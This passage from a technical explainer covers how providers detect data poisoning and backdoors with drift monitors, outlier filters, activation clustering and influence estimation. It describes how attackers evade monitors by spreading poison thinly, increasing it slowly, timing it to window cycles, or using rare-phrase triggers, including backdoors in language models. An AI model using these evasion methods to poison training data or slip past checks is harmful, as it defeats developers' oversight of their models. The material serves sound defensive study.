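Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend using the chi-square formula only with at least 400 records in each sample and at least five expected records in every bin. A bin that is empty in one sample makes the PSI infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each sample with the average of the two. It was slightly less sensitive in Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulations, detecting a change 27% of the time with 200 records per sample, against 32% for the PSI.

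### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The PSI depends on where someone draws the bins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test doesn't need any. For every value x, it takes the share of records at or below x in each sample, written F(x), and finds the largest gap:

> D = maxₓ |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

In the domain-age example, the cumulative shares at the bin edges are 25%, 50% and 75% in the reference data and 20%, 45% and 70% in the new mail, so D is at least 0.05. A gap of 0.05 becomes significant at the 5% level once each sample has about 1,500 records.

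With enough data, the KS test reacts to tiny changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5% in samples of 100,000. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning chance would rarely produce a gap this large, while the PSI is only 0.0001. They argue that no bank should worry about a change this small. Someone looking for poisoned data might disagree, since half a percent of 100,000 records is 500 records.

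The test also needs values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit categories such as "branch", "phone" and "online". According to DataEval, the test is most sensitive in the middle of a distribution, and the related Anderson–Darling test is better at detecting changes in rare, extreme values.

### Comparing all the features together

Checking one feature at a time misses changes in how features combine. Suppose half the messages in the reference mail have many links and come from new domains, while the other half have few links and come from old domains. In the new mail, the pairing is reversed. Each feature still splits 50–50, so the PSI and the KS statistic are both zero.

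Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects the reversal. It starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two records are. A common choice is

> k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

This is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart. With x and x′ drawn from the reference data, y and y′ from the new data, and E meaning the average,

> MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

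The result is zero if records are as similar across the two samples as within them. With the two features coded as +1 or −1 and σ = 4, the average similarity is 0.568 within each sample and 0.368 across samples, so MMD² = 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40.

To check whether such a value could be due to chance, the monitor pools the records, splits them at random many times, and recalculates MMD² for each split. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) credits the test to a 2012 paper by Gretton and colleagues. The test's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because doubling the number of records quadruples the number of pairs.

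Another method is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Label every old record 0 and every new record 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the records set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, the result of guessing.

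If the two samples come from the same distribution, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart on N test records has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1 / (2√N). With 1,000 test records, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. With 200, the threshold is about 55.8%. By their formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would reach significance 94% of the time with 1,000 test records and 41% of the time with 200.

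In their experiments, a small neural network distinguished research papers on different subjects in every trial, across five pairs of subjects and with at most 394 test papers. The method also lets an investigator start with the records that the classifier most confidently labels as new.

### Detectors for streams

The tests above compare two complete batches, but a spam filter receives messages one at a time, and its provider wants an alarm soon after a change.

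The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced in 2004, tracks the model's mistakes. After i messages with an error rate of pᵢ, the standard deviation of that rate is

> sᵢ = √(pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) / i)

DDM stores the values of pᵢ and sᵢ from when their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2 × s_min and signals drift when the sum reaches p_min + 3 × s_min. The model then learns from scratch, using the examples that arrived since the warning.

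Suppose the filter misclassifies 3% of its first 1,000 messages and 10% of those that follow. The warning comes after about 80 more messages and the drift alarm after about 175. If the filter had first handled 10,000 messages at 3%, the drift alarm would take about 500 messages, because the new mistakes would be averaged over a longer record with few errors.

DDM needs the correct label for every message it counts. In an artificial test by Gama and colleagues, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2% after the rule behind the labels had changed. They expected no drift in census data from a single point in time, and DDM raised no alarm on it.

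ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, comes from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a window of recent values and tries splitting it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ too much, it drops the older values, so the window shrinks after a change and grows in quiet periods. For values between 0 and 1, the simplest version uses the limit

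> ε = √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ½ × ln(4 × (n₀ + n₁) / δ) )

where δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. Suppose 40% of the last 1,000 messages contained a link, and the share suddenly rises to 60%. With δ = 0.05, ADWIN detects the change after about 170 new messages.

A drift monitor can track a model's errors or measurements of its input. Input measurements need no labels. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) compared detectors without true labels and found that ADWIN could run unchanged, while DDM needed generated substitute labels.

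### How well the detectors work

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared batch methods on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. They rotated, shifted and enlarged images, and added noise to them. They also removed images of one class and made small changes designed to fool a classifier. Some tests combined two of these changes. The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and the samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

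The best method overall used a trained image classifier that outputs ten probabilities for each image, one per class. Rabanser and colleagues ran a KS test on each class's probabilities and raised an alarm if any p-value was below 0.05 / 10, a safeguard called the Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often four of the methods detected a shift.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
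|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on classifier outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The percentages depend on which shifts were tested, because some were much harder to detect than others. With 10,000 images, the best method always detected strong noise but detected weak noise only 10% of the time. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of shifts that affected every image and 54% of those that affected one in ten. Most poisoning affects far fewer than one in ten images. Rabanser and colleagues also did not offer their method as a defence against determined attackers.

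They also found a shift in MNIST that nobody had introduced deliberately. The sixes in the official training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The difference was highly statistically significant but did not harm the classifier. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they suggest labelling a few of the records that look most unlike the old data and checking the model's accuracy on them.

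Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 drift detectors for data streams on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each type of change. The table gives average ranks for sudden changes, where 1 is best and 14 is worst. ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs, and the other four detectors in the table track the classifier's errors.

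| Detector | One class gets another's label | One class becomes rarer | Features swap places | High values of one feature disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 1.1 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| STEPD | 2.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| ADWIN | 7.1 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| DDM | 9.9 | 6.0 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| ABCD(X) | 13.1 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 12.7 |

ABCD(X) was the best at detecting swapped features and nearly the worst at detecting swapped labels, as expected, since it doesn't use labels. It also did badly when high values of a feature disappeared, even though that is a change in the inputs. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual. The benchmark supplied the correct label immediately after every prediction, which favours detectors that track errors, so a bank that waits a year for its labels could not expect the same results.

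### Text and images

A single pixel or letter carries little information about a picture or a message, so monitors usually work on embeddings. An embedding is a row of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes so that similar items get similar rows. The provider can pass old and new messages through the same text model and compare the two sets of rows. DataEval, which deals with images, recommends MMD for this comparison because testing each number separately could require thousands of tests. A method that needs less computation measures how far each new item is from its ten nearest neighbours in the reference data.

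Both methods depend on what the network has learned to represent. If a small patch in the corner of a picture hardly moves the picture's embedding, the monitor will miss the patch. Replacing the embedding network with a newer version changes every row even when the data stays the same, so the reference rows have to be recomputed to avoid false alarms.

DataEval also describes monitoring the model's uncertainty through the entropy of its class probabilities:

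> H = −Σᵢ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Predicted probabilities of 90% and 10% give an entropy of H = 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. A rise in typical entropy suggests that the model is receiving unfamiliar inputs. Entropy monitoring ignores changes that don't affect the model's predictions, such as slightly different lighting, but it also misses inputs that the model gets wrong with confidence.

### Choosing the reference data and the window

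The reference can be a fixed sample, such as the training data, or a rolling one, such as last week's mail. A rolling reference adapts to ordinary change but can miss a slow shift. Suppose the first bin in the domain-age example loses half a percentage point each week and the last bin gains it. After ten weeks, the PSI against the original data is 0.02, but each week-to-week comparison gives only about 0.0002, because the index grows roughly with the square of the change. A provider can use both references. Seasonal data may also need a reference from the same time of year.

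The window of new data must be long enough to reveal a change worth knowing about. With the 14,000 training messages as the reference and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chi-square formula implies that about 560 new messages give an 80% chance of detecting the shift to 20%, 25%, 25% and 30%. If the reference contains only 500 messages, no window is long enough to give an 80% chance of detecting it. Ba notes that, in general, a longer window can't make up for a reference that is too small.

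Long windows also dilute brief changes. If a shift lasts one day and the window covers 30, each bin's share of messages changes by a thirtieth as much as it would in a one-day window, and the PSI falls about 900-fold. The longer window holds 30 times as many messages, which recovers only part of the lost sensitivity.

Monitoring many features multiplies the false alarms. The spam filter has 502, so testing each at the 5% level produces about 25 false alarms per check on average. The Bonferroni correction lowers the limit for each p-value to 0.05 / 502, or about 0.0001, which makes real changes easier to miss. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

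> p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / K) × α

Benjamini–Hochberg then flags the k features with the smallest p-values, aiming to keep false alarms, on average, to a share α of flagged features. If five of the 502 features have p-values of 0.0004 and the rest are unremarkable, Bonferroni flags none of them, but Benjamini–Hochberg flags all five because 0.0004 is below 5 / 502 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005. Neither method corrects for repeating the check every day.

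### When the reference data is already poisoned

All these methods treat the reference data as normal. If the same poison is in 3% of the reference messages and 3% of the new messages, the two samples match and the PSI is close to zero. The monitor might raise an alarm only when the attacker stops, which would lead the provider to investigate clean data.

Tracking errors doesn't solve this, because the predictions of a model trained on false labels match later labels that are false in the same way, so DDM records few errors. Updating the reference data automatically adds another risk, since poisoned data that passes one check becomes part of the reference for the next.

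The provider can reduce the danger by keeping a smaller reference set from a separate source, having people check its labels, and storing its hash where the staff who handle the training data can't change it. For the domain-age example, this set would need somewhat more than 540 messages to make an 80% chance of detection possible. Checking that many by hand is feasible for e-mail but much harder for a dataset as varied as the text used to train a language model.

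## Which poisoning do distribution and drift monitors catch?

Even with a clean reference, a distribution monitor detects poison only when the poison changes the data more than random variation does. Many of the attacks described so far use too little poison to cause such a change. Monitors work better on small parts of the data, such as the records from one source, and worse when the attacker adds the poison slowly.

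### Why small amounts of poison disappear

Let P be the distribution of clean records and Q the distribution of poisoned ones. If a share ε of the data is poison, the monitor receives the mixture

> M = (1 − ε) × P + ε × Q

Take any group of records A, such as messages from domains less than a month old. Its share of the mixture differs from its share of the clean data by

> M(A) − P(A) = ε × (Q(A) − P(A))

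Q(A) and P(A) both lie between 0 and 1, so this difference can't exceed ε, whatever the attacker puts in the poison. The largest difference over all possible groups is the total variation distance between M and P. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest difference over groups of the form "values at or below x", so it can't exceed ε either.

Chance also produces a gap between two samples. With n records in each, a KS gap is significant at the 5% level when

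> D > 1.36 × √(2 / n)

If 0.1% of the data is poisoned (ε = 0.1%), the threshold falls to ε only when each sample has about 3.7 million records. The population stability index (PSI) does no better. If all the poison lands in one of four equal bins, that bin's share rises from 25% to 25.075%, and the PSI rises by about 0.000003. Poison would have to make up about 20% of the data to raise the PSI to 0.1, the usual cutoff for a noticeable change.

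| Share of poison (ε) | Records needed in each sample for the KS threshold to fall to ε | PSI with all the poison in one of four bins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 0.028 |
| 1% | 37,000 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 million | 0.000003 |
| 0.01% | 370 million | 0.00000003 |

These are the worst cases for the attacker, because the poisoned records in them have values unlike those of clean records. An attacker who copies ordinary values changes the distribution even less.

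Comparing all the features together doesn't remove the limit. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) between M and P is ε² times that between Q and P, so at ε = 0.1% it is a millionth as large. At the same ε, a classifier trained to tell old data from new can be right at most 50% + ε/2 of the time, or 50.05%, and it needs about 2.7 million test records to show that this is significantly better than chance.

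Because the spam filter has only 14,000 reference messages, the KS threshold stays above 1.1% however much new mail the provider collects, and the monitor is unlikely to detect poison that makes up a smaller share of the mail. For the 250 poisoned documents that worked on a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the formula shows that detection would require 1.4 trillion tokens in each sample, which is more than the model's training set.

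Even small amounts of poison are detectable in principle. At ε = 0.1%, a random sample of 3,000 records has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned record. If every poisoned record contains a phrase that no clean record has, someone who knew the phrase could find them all with a text search. Monitors miss such poison because they average the poisoned records with the clean ones.

### Monitoring by source, phrase and group

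Suppose one source supplies 1% of the data and all the poison comes from it. Poison that makes up 0.1% of all the data is then 10% of that source. A KS test on the source alone needs about 370 records in each sample, and the source supplies that many once the whole dataset reaches 37,000 records. A provider with 100 such sources would run 100 tests, and the Bonferroni correction would raise the requirement to about 830 records per source, which is still far fewer than 3.7 million.

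An attacker can defeat separate tests of each source by spreading the poison evenly, so that each of the 100 sources contains 0.1%. Buying expired domains is a fairly cheap way to do this. New sources have no history to compare with, so the provider might hold back their first records until someone has checked a sample.

Whether counting rare phrases detects poisoning depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their share. If a phrase is equally common in two batches of the same size, each appearance is as likely to fall in the old batch as in the new one, so the probability that all k appearances fall in the new batch is 1/2ᵏ. With the Bonferroni correction, a monitor that tracks 100,000 phrases would therefore flag a phrase that appears in 21 new records and no old ones. A monitor that tracks a trillion phrases would need 45 new records, still well below 250.

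Many harmless phrases would also pass this test. A new product, a news event or a footer copied across a website can put a phrase in hundreds of records at once. Removing duplicates and counting each website once would help, but people would still have to review the remaining phrases. An attacker can also use a writing style or an unusual combination of common words as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

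Neither method detects flipped labels, which leave the inputs unchanged. The provider can look for those by tracking the labels within each group. Suppose 700 of the 14,000 messages are in a minority language, half of them spam, and an insider relabels 70 legitimate ones as spam. Compared with an earlier batch of the same size, the spam share across all mail rises from 50% to 50.5%, less than one standard error. Within the minority-language group, it rises from 50% to 60%, about 3.8 standard errors.

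The insider could hide this change by flipping 35 labels in each direction, which keeps the group's spam share at 50%. Tracking the proportions would then miss the tampering, but rechecking labels would still work. If a second person relabelled 30 random messages from the group, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one flipped label. They would probably find some honest mistakes too, so they would need to know the usual error rate to tell whether there were more errors than normal.

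### Poisoning a detector slowly

A monitor that regularly updates its reference can learn to accept an attack. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested this on a detector of unusual traffic in Abilene, the Internet2 backbone network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the four directions in which traffic on 54 links, measured every five minutes, varied most. It raised an alarm when a measurement lay too far from the pattern these directions described. The operator retrained it each week on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it had flagged.

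The attacker wanted to send a flood of traffic along one route without setting off the alarm. They first added useless traffic, or "chaff", to that route, mostly when it was already busy, so the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an earlier summary by the same team, reports that the untampered detector missed 4% of floods. A week of chaff that raised traffic on the route by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% rise increased it to 24%. In the 2009 paper, an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% with 10% more traffic and to over 90% with about 30% more. The researchers considered such knowledge unrealistic and included this case to find the limits of the attack.

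In the slow version, "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased the traffic by only 5% each week. After three weeks, half of the floods went undetected. Each week's detector was trained on chaff that the previous week's detector had accepted, so no single step looked unusual. The team tested this version on simulated traffic with no long-term trend, because Abilene's real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week. Natural changes that large would make an attacker's changes even harder to notice.

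Rubinstein and colleagues also built a more robust detector. PCA measures variation with the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can dominate. They replaced it with the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their median. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation, after the usual scaling, is 1.5. If an attacker changes the 12 to 60, the standard deviation rises to 22.6, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1.5. The robust detector performed much better than PCA under poisoning and almost as well without it.

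### Patterns that drift detectors miss

Some changes escape detection however much data the monitor has. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) identifies such changes for detectors that compare two windows of data. These detectors miss a change if the average distribution is the same in both windows at every comparison.

For example, a provider might always compare the last seven days of mail with the seven days before. If the attacker sends poison every Monday, each window contains one Monday's worth, so the two windows match. The start of the campaign would still be visible, unless the attacker began before the monitoring did or built up slowly. A second monitor with five-day windows would reveal the pattern, because only some of those windows contain a Monday.

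Hinder and colleagues confirmed this with streams of 1,000 records that alternated between two distributions. When the pattern repeated every 100 records, an MMD test on adjacent windows of 100 records gave a lowest p-value between 0.27 and 0.39 across the middle 80% of 500 runs, far too high to raise an alarm. With a fixed reference of 150 records, or a reference that grew over time, the p-value was 0.00. Because each windowing scheme misses different changes, running several together catches more of them.

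In tests on a water supply network, a detector with one-day windows raised alarms at weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week windows, it mostly stopped raising weekend alarms and detected a leak. A provider can choose windows that cancel out a known weekly cycle, but the detector will then also miss poison that follows that cycle.

### Telling an attack from natural drift

Natural drift happens regardless of which model a provider uses. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that an attacker watches the model and adapts to it, and may also learn how the drift detector behaves. Most detectors treat both kinds of drift the same way.

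Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe two ways to poison a model that keeps learning from a stream. An attacker can insert scattered false records, which slow the model's adaptation to real changes, or coordinated ones that imitate a new pattern and may set off a drift alarm. The alarm then helps the attacker, because many systems respond by replacing the old model with one trained on recent records, including the false ones.

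Two attacks were tested on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records: flipping 5% to 25% of the labels, and inserting 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial records. Five standard detectors coped with the lower rates of flipped labels but failed as the rate rose. The blocks did more damage, although they never made up more than about 2.5% of a stream. With enough blocks, the classifier did worse than random guessing whichever of the five detectors was used.

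The paper's own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent records and signals drift when the trend in its errors changes. It limits the influence of extreme records and switches off inputs that look corrupted. It ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks, with an average robustness score of 0.82 for flipped labels and 0.75 for the blocks, against 0.66 and 0.46 for the best standard detector. The ranking is more informative than the scores because the paper's formula defines the score as a loss of accuracy, but higher values count as better in its tables.

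This is limited evidence that the detector can tell attacks from drift. Korycki and Krawczyk measured the classifier's accuracy, not how often the detector correctly identified an attack. They flipped labels at random and did not test an attacker who adapted to the new detector. They also assume that attacks are usually periodic and make up a small part of the stream, but a patient attacker might not follow that pattern.

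More recent work gives mixed results. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, planted a backdoor in malware classifiers by adding a trigger to correctly labeled harmless programs. With 100 such programs added to a training set of more than 22,000 Windows programs, the classifier labeled 87% to 100% of malware carrying the trigger as harmless. To evade detection, the malware also had to stay out of the 500 most unusual programs, which human analysts would inspect.

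CADE, one of the drift detectors, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each program into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the program from them. CADE then measures how far those numbers lie from the average for each class. Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful against CADE. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned programs distinguishable and, lacking space near the harmless average, places programs with the trigger further away. In one configuration, their average distance roughly doubled, from 1.15 to 2.33, as the number of poisoned programs rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, so defenders can't rely on the effect.

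Using drift detectors to choose training data also carries a risk. In the study, the defender retrains on the programs that look least like the old ones, so poison that looks unusual is more likely to be included.

In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn one task after another. They found that an attacker could damage both what a model had already learned and its ability to learn more by corrupting only the current task's images, without knowing anything about the model or the other tasks. They propose detecting a poisoned task from its task vector, which is the change in the model's parameters from training on that task. This might reveal poison that barely changes the input statistics.

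Combining several kinds of monitor also makes sense, because each misses different attacks. *StreamToxWatch* (Begoli, 2023) proposes a system for online learning that watches the inputs, signs of adversarial drift and the model's performance, and sends targeted warnings to other programs. However, the system was an early-stage design, and the paper's abstract reports no test results.

### What the NSA and its partners advise

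The US National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Its rule for telling drift from an attack is that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" more likely come from an attacker.

The rule is reasonable for a first guess, but it fails for Boiling Frog and for any attack too small to show up. Innocent changes can also be abrupt. The guidance lists a company merger and a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres as causes of drift.

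An example with invented numbers shows how useful the rule is to an investigator. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alarms come from attacks, 7 of them abrupt, and the other 990 have innocent causes, 200 of them abrupt. The chance that an alarm comes from an attack is then 7 in 207 (about 3%) if it is abrupt and 3 in 793 (0.4%) if it is gradual. An abrupt alarm is much more likely to come from an attack than a gradual one, but most abrupt alarms still have innocent causes.

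Mistaking poison for drift can do harm, because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain on the latest data, which may contain the poison. The guidance recommends such retraining, but also recommends removing suspicious records before every training run. If there are few poisoned examples, it suggests adding clean ones until the model "forgets" the poison. That advice now looks doubtful for backdoors, because extra clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' tests and sometimes strengthened the poison in Clarke and colleagues' tests.

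The NSA and its partners give more useful advice on record-keeping. They recommend an append-only, cryptographically signed database of every change to the data, with each revision signed by the person who made it. They also advise developers to verify the database's certificate before each training run, and to cancel the run and audit the database if the check fails. This could expose an unauthorised edit to a single record, which no distribution monitor would detect. It doesn't help with records that were already poisoned when the developer collected them.

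### How to investigate an alarm

The investigator should first stop any automatic retraining, to keep the suspect records out of a new model, and save a copy of the data so that the records aren't lost. The next step is to rule out ordinary faults, such as a changed unit of measurement or a new version of the program that computes the features.

Breaking the change down by source often narrows the search. Suppose the share of messages with many links rises from 10% to 11% in a batch of 20,000, or 200 extra messages. If a source that supplied 1,000 messages went from 10% to 28%, it accounts for 180 of them. If every source rose by about one point, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the season, the processing code or someone with access to the storage. When the labels have changed, a breakdown by labeller can help in the same way.

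The investigator can then compare when the change began with the timing of other events. A web domain may have changed owner shortly before its pages changed, or a burst of edits may have come just before a scheduled copy of Wikipedia was made. For stored data, access logs from a separate server show who changed the records and when.

Retraining without the suspect records tests whether they caused the harm. Removing any data changes a model a little, so the investigator also needs a control that leaves out the same number of randomly chosen records, and should train both versions with several random seeds. Suppose the filter blocks 22% of legitimate minority-language mail. If it still blocks 20% to 24% after random removals but only 2% to 4% without the suspect records, those records are very probably the cause. They could still be honest mistakes, so the result doesn't prove an attack.

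This comparison can miss a backdoor if the test mail lacks the trigger, but the suspect records may contain it. The investigator can run the new model, which was trained without those records, on them and look for predictions that differ from their labels, although this won't expose clean-label poison. If 50 suspect messages are labeled "legitimate" and the new model classifies 45 of them as spam, someone should read them.

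Retraining a large language model for every alarm would cost too much. For some backdoors, a smaller model can be tested instead, since the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with model size in Souly and colleagues' tests. The smaller model should train on the suspect records together with the rest of the data, since some poison has no effect by itself.

### Which monitor suits which attack

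The ratings in this table are judgements based on the calculations and experiments above, not measured detection rates. "Errors on trusted labels" means regularly testing the model on separately sourced examples whose labels people have checked.

| Attack | All inputs together | Inputs by source | Rare phrases | Labels by group | Errors on trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of very unusual records | Likely | Likely | Likely | Sometimes | Likely |
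| 0.1% poison from one small source | Rarely | Likely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| 0.1% poison spread over many sources | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Backdoor with a fixed, rare phrase | Rarely | Sometimes | Likely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Clean-label poison with small changes | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| One-way label flips in a small group | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Likely | Sometimes |
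| Random label flips throughout the data | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Slow increase, with a fixed reference | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Slow increase, with a rolling reference | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Poison already in the reference data | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Changed hyper-parameters, clean data | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

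## Can poisoned examples or backdoors be found directly?

A distribution monitor compares whole batches, so it can raise an alarm without identifying which records are bad. Removing the poisoned records requires a method that scores each record separately. A developer looking for a backdoor in a model that someone else trained has to examine the model itself.

### Removing outliers

The simplest methods assume that poisoned records look unusual. One version works like this:

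1. Compute the average of every feature for each label.
2. Measure how far each record lies from the average for its own label.
3. Remove the records with the largest distances, such as the top 1%.

For a record with features xᵢⱼ and label averages μⱼ, the distance is

> dᵢ = √( Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − μⱼ)² )

This catches crude poison, such as the messages with 40 links, but it gets weaker as the number of features grows. Suppose the spam filter's 502 features are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary message then has a squared distance of about 502, give or take 32. A poisoned message that is ordinary except for one feature five standard deviations out has a squared distance of about 526, which is within that range. Someone looking at that feature alone would notice the message, because fewer than one value in a million is so extreme.

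Other methods look for outliers in what a neural network has learned instead of in the raw features. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, including 500 altered by clean-label attacks. One of them, deep k-NN, removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Depending on the attack, it removed an average of 205 to 406 images, of which 19 to 219 were poisoned.

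EPIC removes images whose gradients are isolated from the rest during training. Against an attack on networks trained from scratch, it discarded about 20,000 images, including fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned ones. Discarding 20,000 images at random would have removed about 200 of the poisoned ones. But the attack's success rate still fell from 75–100% to 5–10%, perhaps because a few of the poisoned images did most of the harm. So the number of poisoned images a filter removes doesn't fully measure how well it protects a model.

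### Clustering and spectral analysis of activations

A neural network turns each input into several rows of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. If a model has learned a trigger, the activations of the poisoned examples may stand apart even when the examples look ordinary. Activation clustering looks for such a group:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations in the final layer.
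3. Split the examples of each label into two clusters.
4. Flag the smaller cluster as poison.

A clustering program set to produce two clusters will split clean data too, so the developer still has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning.

Spectral analysis gives each example a score instead. For each label, it finds the direction v in which the activations hᵢ vary most around their average h̄, and computes

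> sᵢ = (v · (hᵢ − h̄))²

The developer then removes the examples with the highest scores. To see when this works, suppose poison makes up a share p of one class and lies a distance Δ from the clean examples, in a direction where the clean examples have variance σ². The total variance in that direction is

> σ² + p × (1 − p) × Δ²

With σ = 1, Δ = 5 and p = 10%, the variance rises from 1 to 3.25. With p = 0.1%, it rises only to 1.02, a change too small to notice.

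Harmless differences between examples can also hide the poison. If light and dark backgrounds produce a variance of 10 in another direction, v will point along that direction instead of the trigger's. The SPECTRE method estimates the normal variation within each class, using statistics that a few extreme examples can't distort. It then rescales the data so that the normal variance is 1 in every direction. The background variance drops from 10 to 1, while the variance along the trigger's direction stays at 3.25.

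Han and colleagues tested these methods on four backdoors, each planted in 10% of one CIFAR-10 class without changing any labels. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after the developer filtered the data and retrained the model.

| Defence | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
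| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90–94% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46–55% |

Activation clustering almost eliminated one backdoor but had almost no effect on the other three. FLARE, which combines activations from every hidden layer, suppressed all four, but it discarded so much clean data that the model got about half its answers wrong. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell in advance which of these results will apply.

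### Tracing a bad output to its training examples

When a model has already made a suspicious mistake, a developer can work backwards from it. Influence estimation asks how much the loss on a test input t would change if a training example z were missing. Answering this exactly for the spam filter would take 14,000 retrainings, one for each message. Influence functions approximate the answer from the finished model:

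> influence of z on t ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss in every direction. The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which isn't true of neural networks.

A method called TracIn follows the training run instead. Whenever z was in a batch, TracIn estimates how far that training step lowered the loss on t, then adds up the results:

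> influence of z on t ≈ Σ (η / b) × ∇L(z) · ∇L(t)

where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. The developer has to save copies of the parameters during training to compute this.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found a flaw in both formulas. Models often fit poisoned examples very well, and an example that the model fits well has a tiny gradient, so it appears to have little influence. Suppose the target's gradient has length 1. A poisoned message has a gradient of length 0.01 that points in the same direction as the target's, while a clean message that the model fits poorly has a gradient of length 0.5 that points mostly elsewhere, with a cosine of 0.2. The poisoned message scores 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the clean one scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients changes the scores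 to 1 and 0.2, so the poisoned message ranks higher.

They demonstrated the flaw by mixing 150 handwritten zeros into 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes. When they looked for the training examples that had most influenced the model's answer on a new zero, the existing methods failed to identify the zeros in the training data. The corrected methods scored up to 25 times higher on a combined measure of precision and recall. In the best cases, they found every malicious example in an attack without flagging a clean one.

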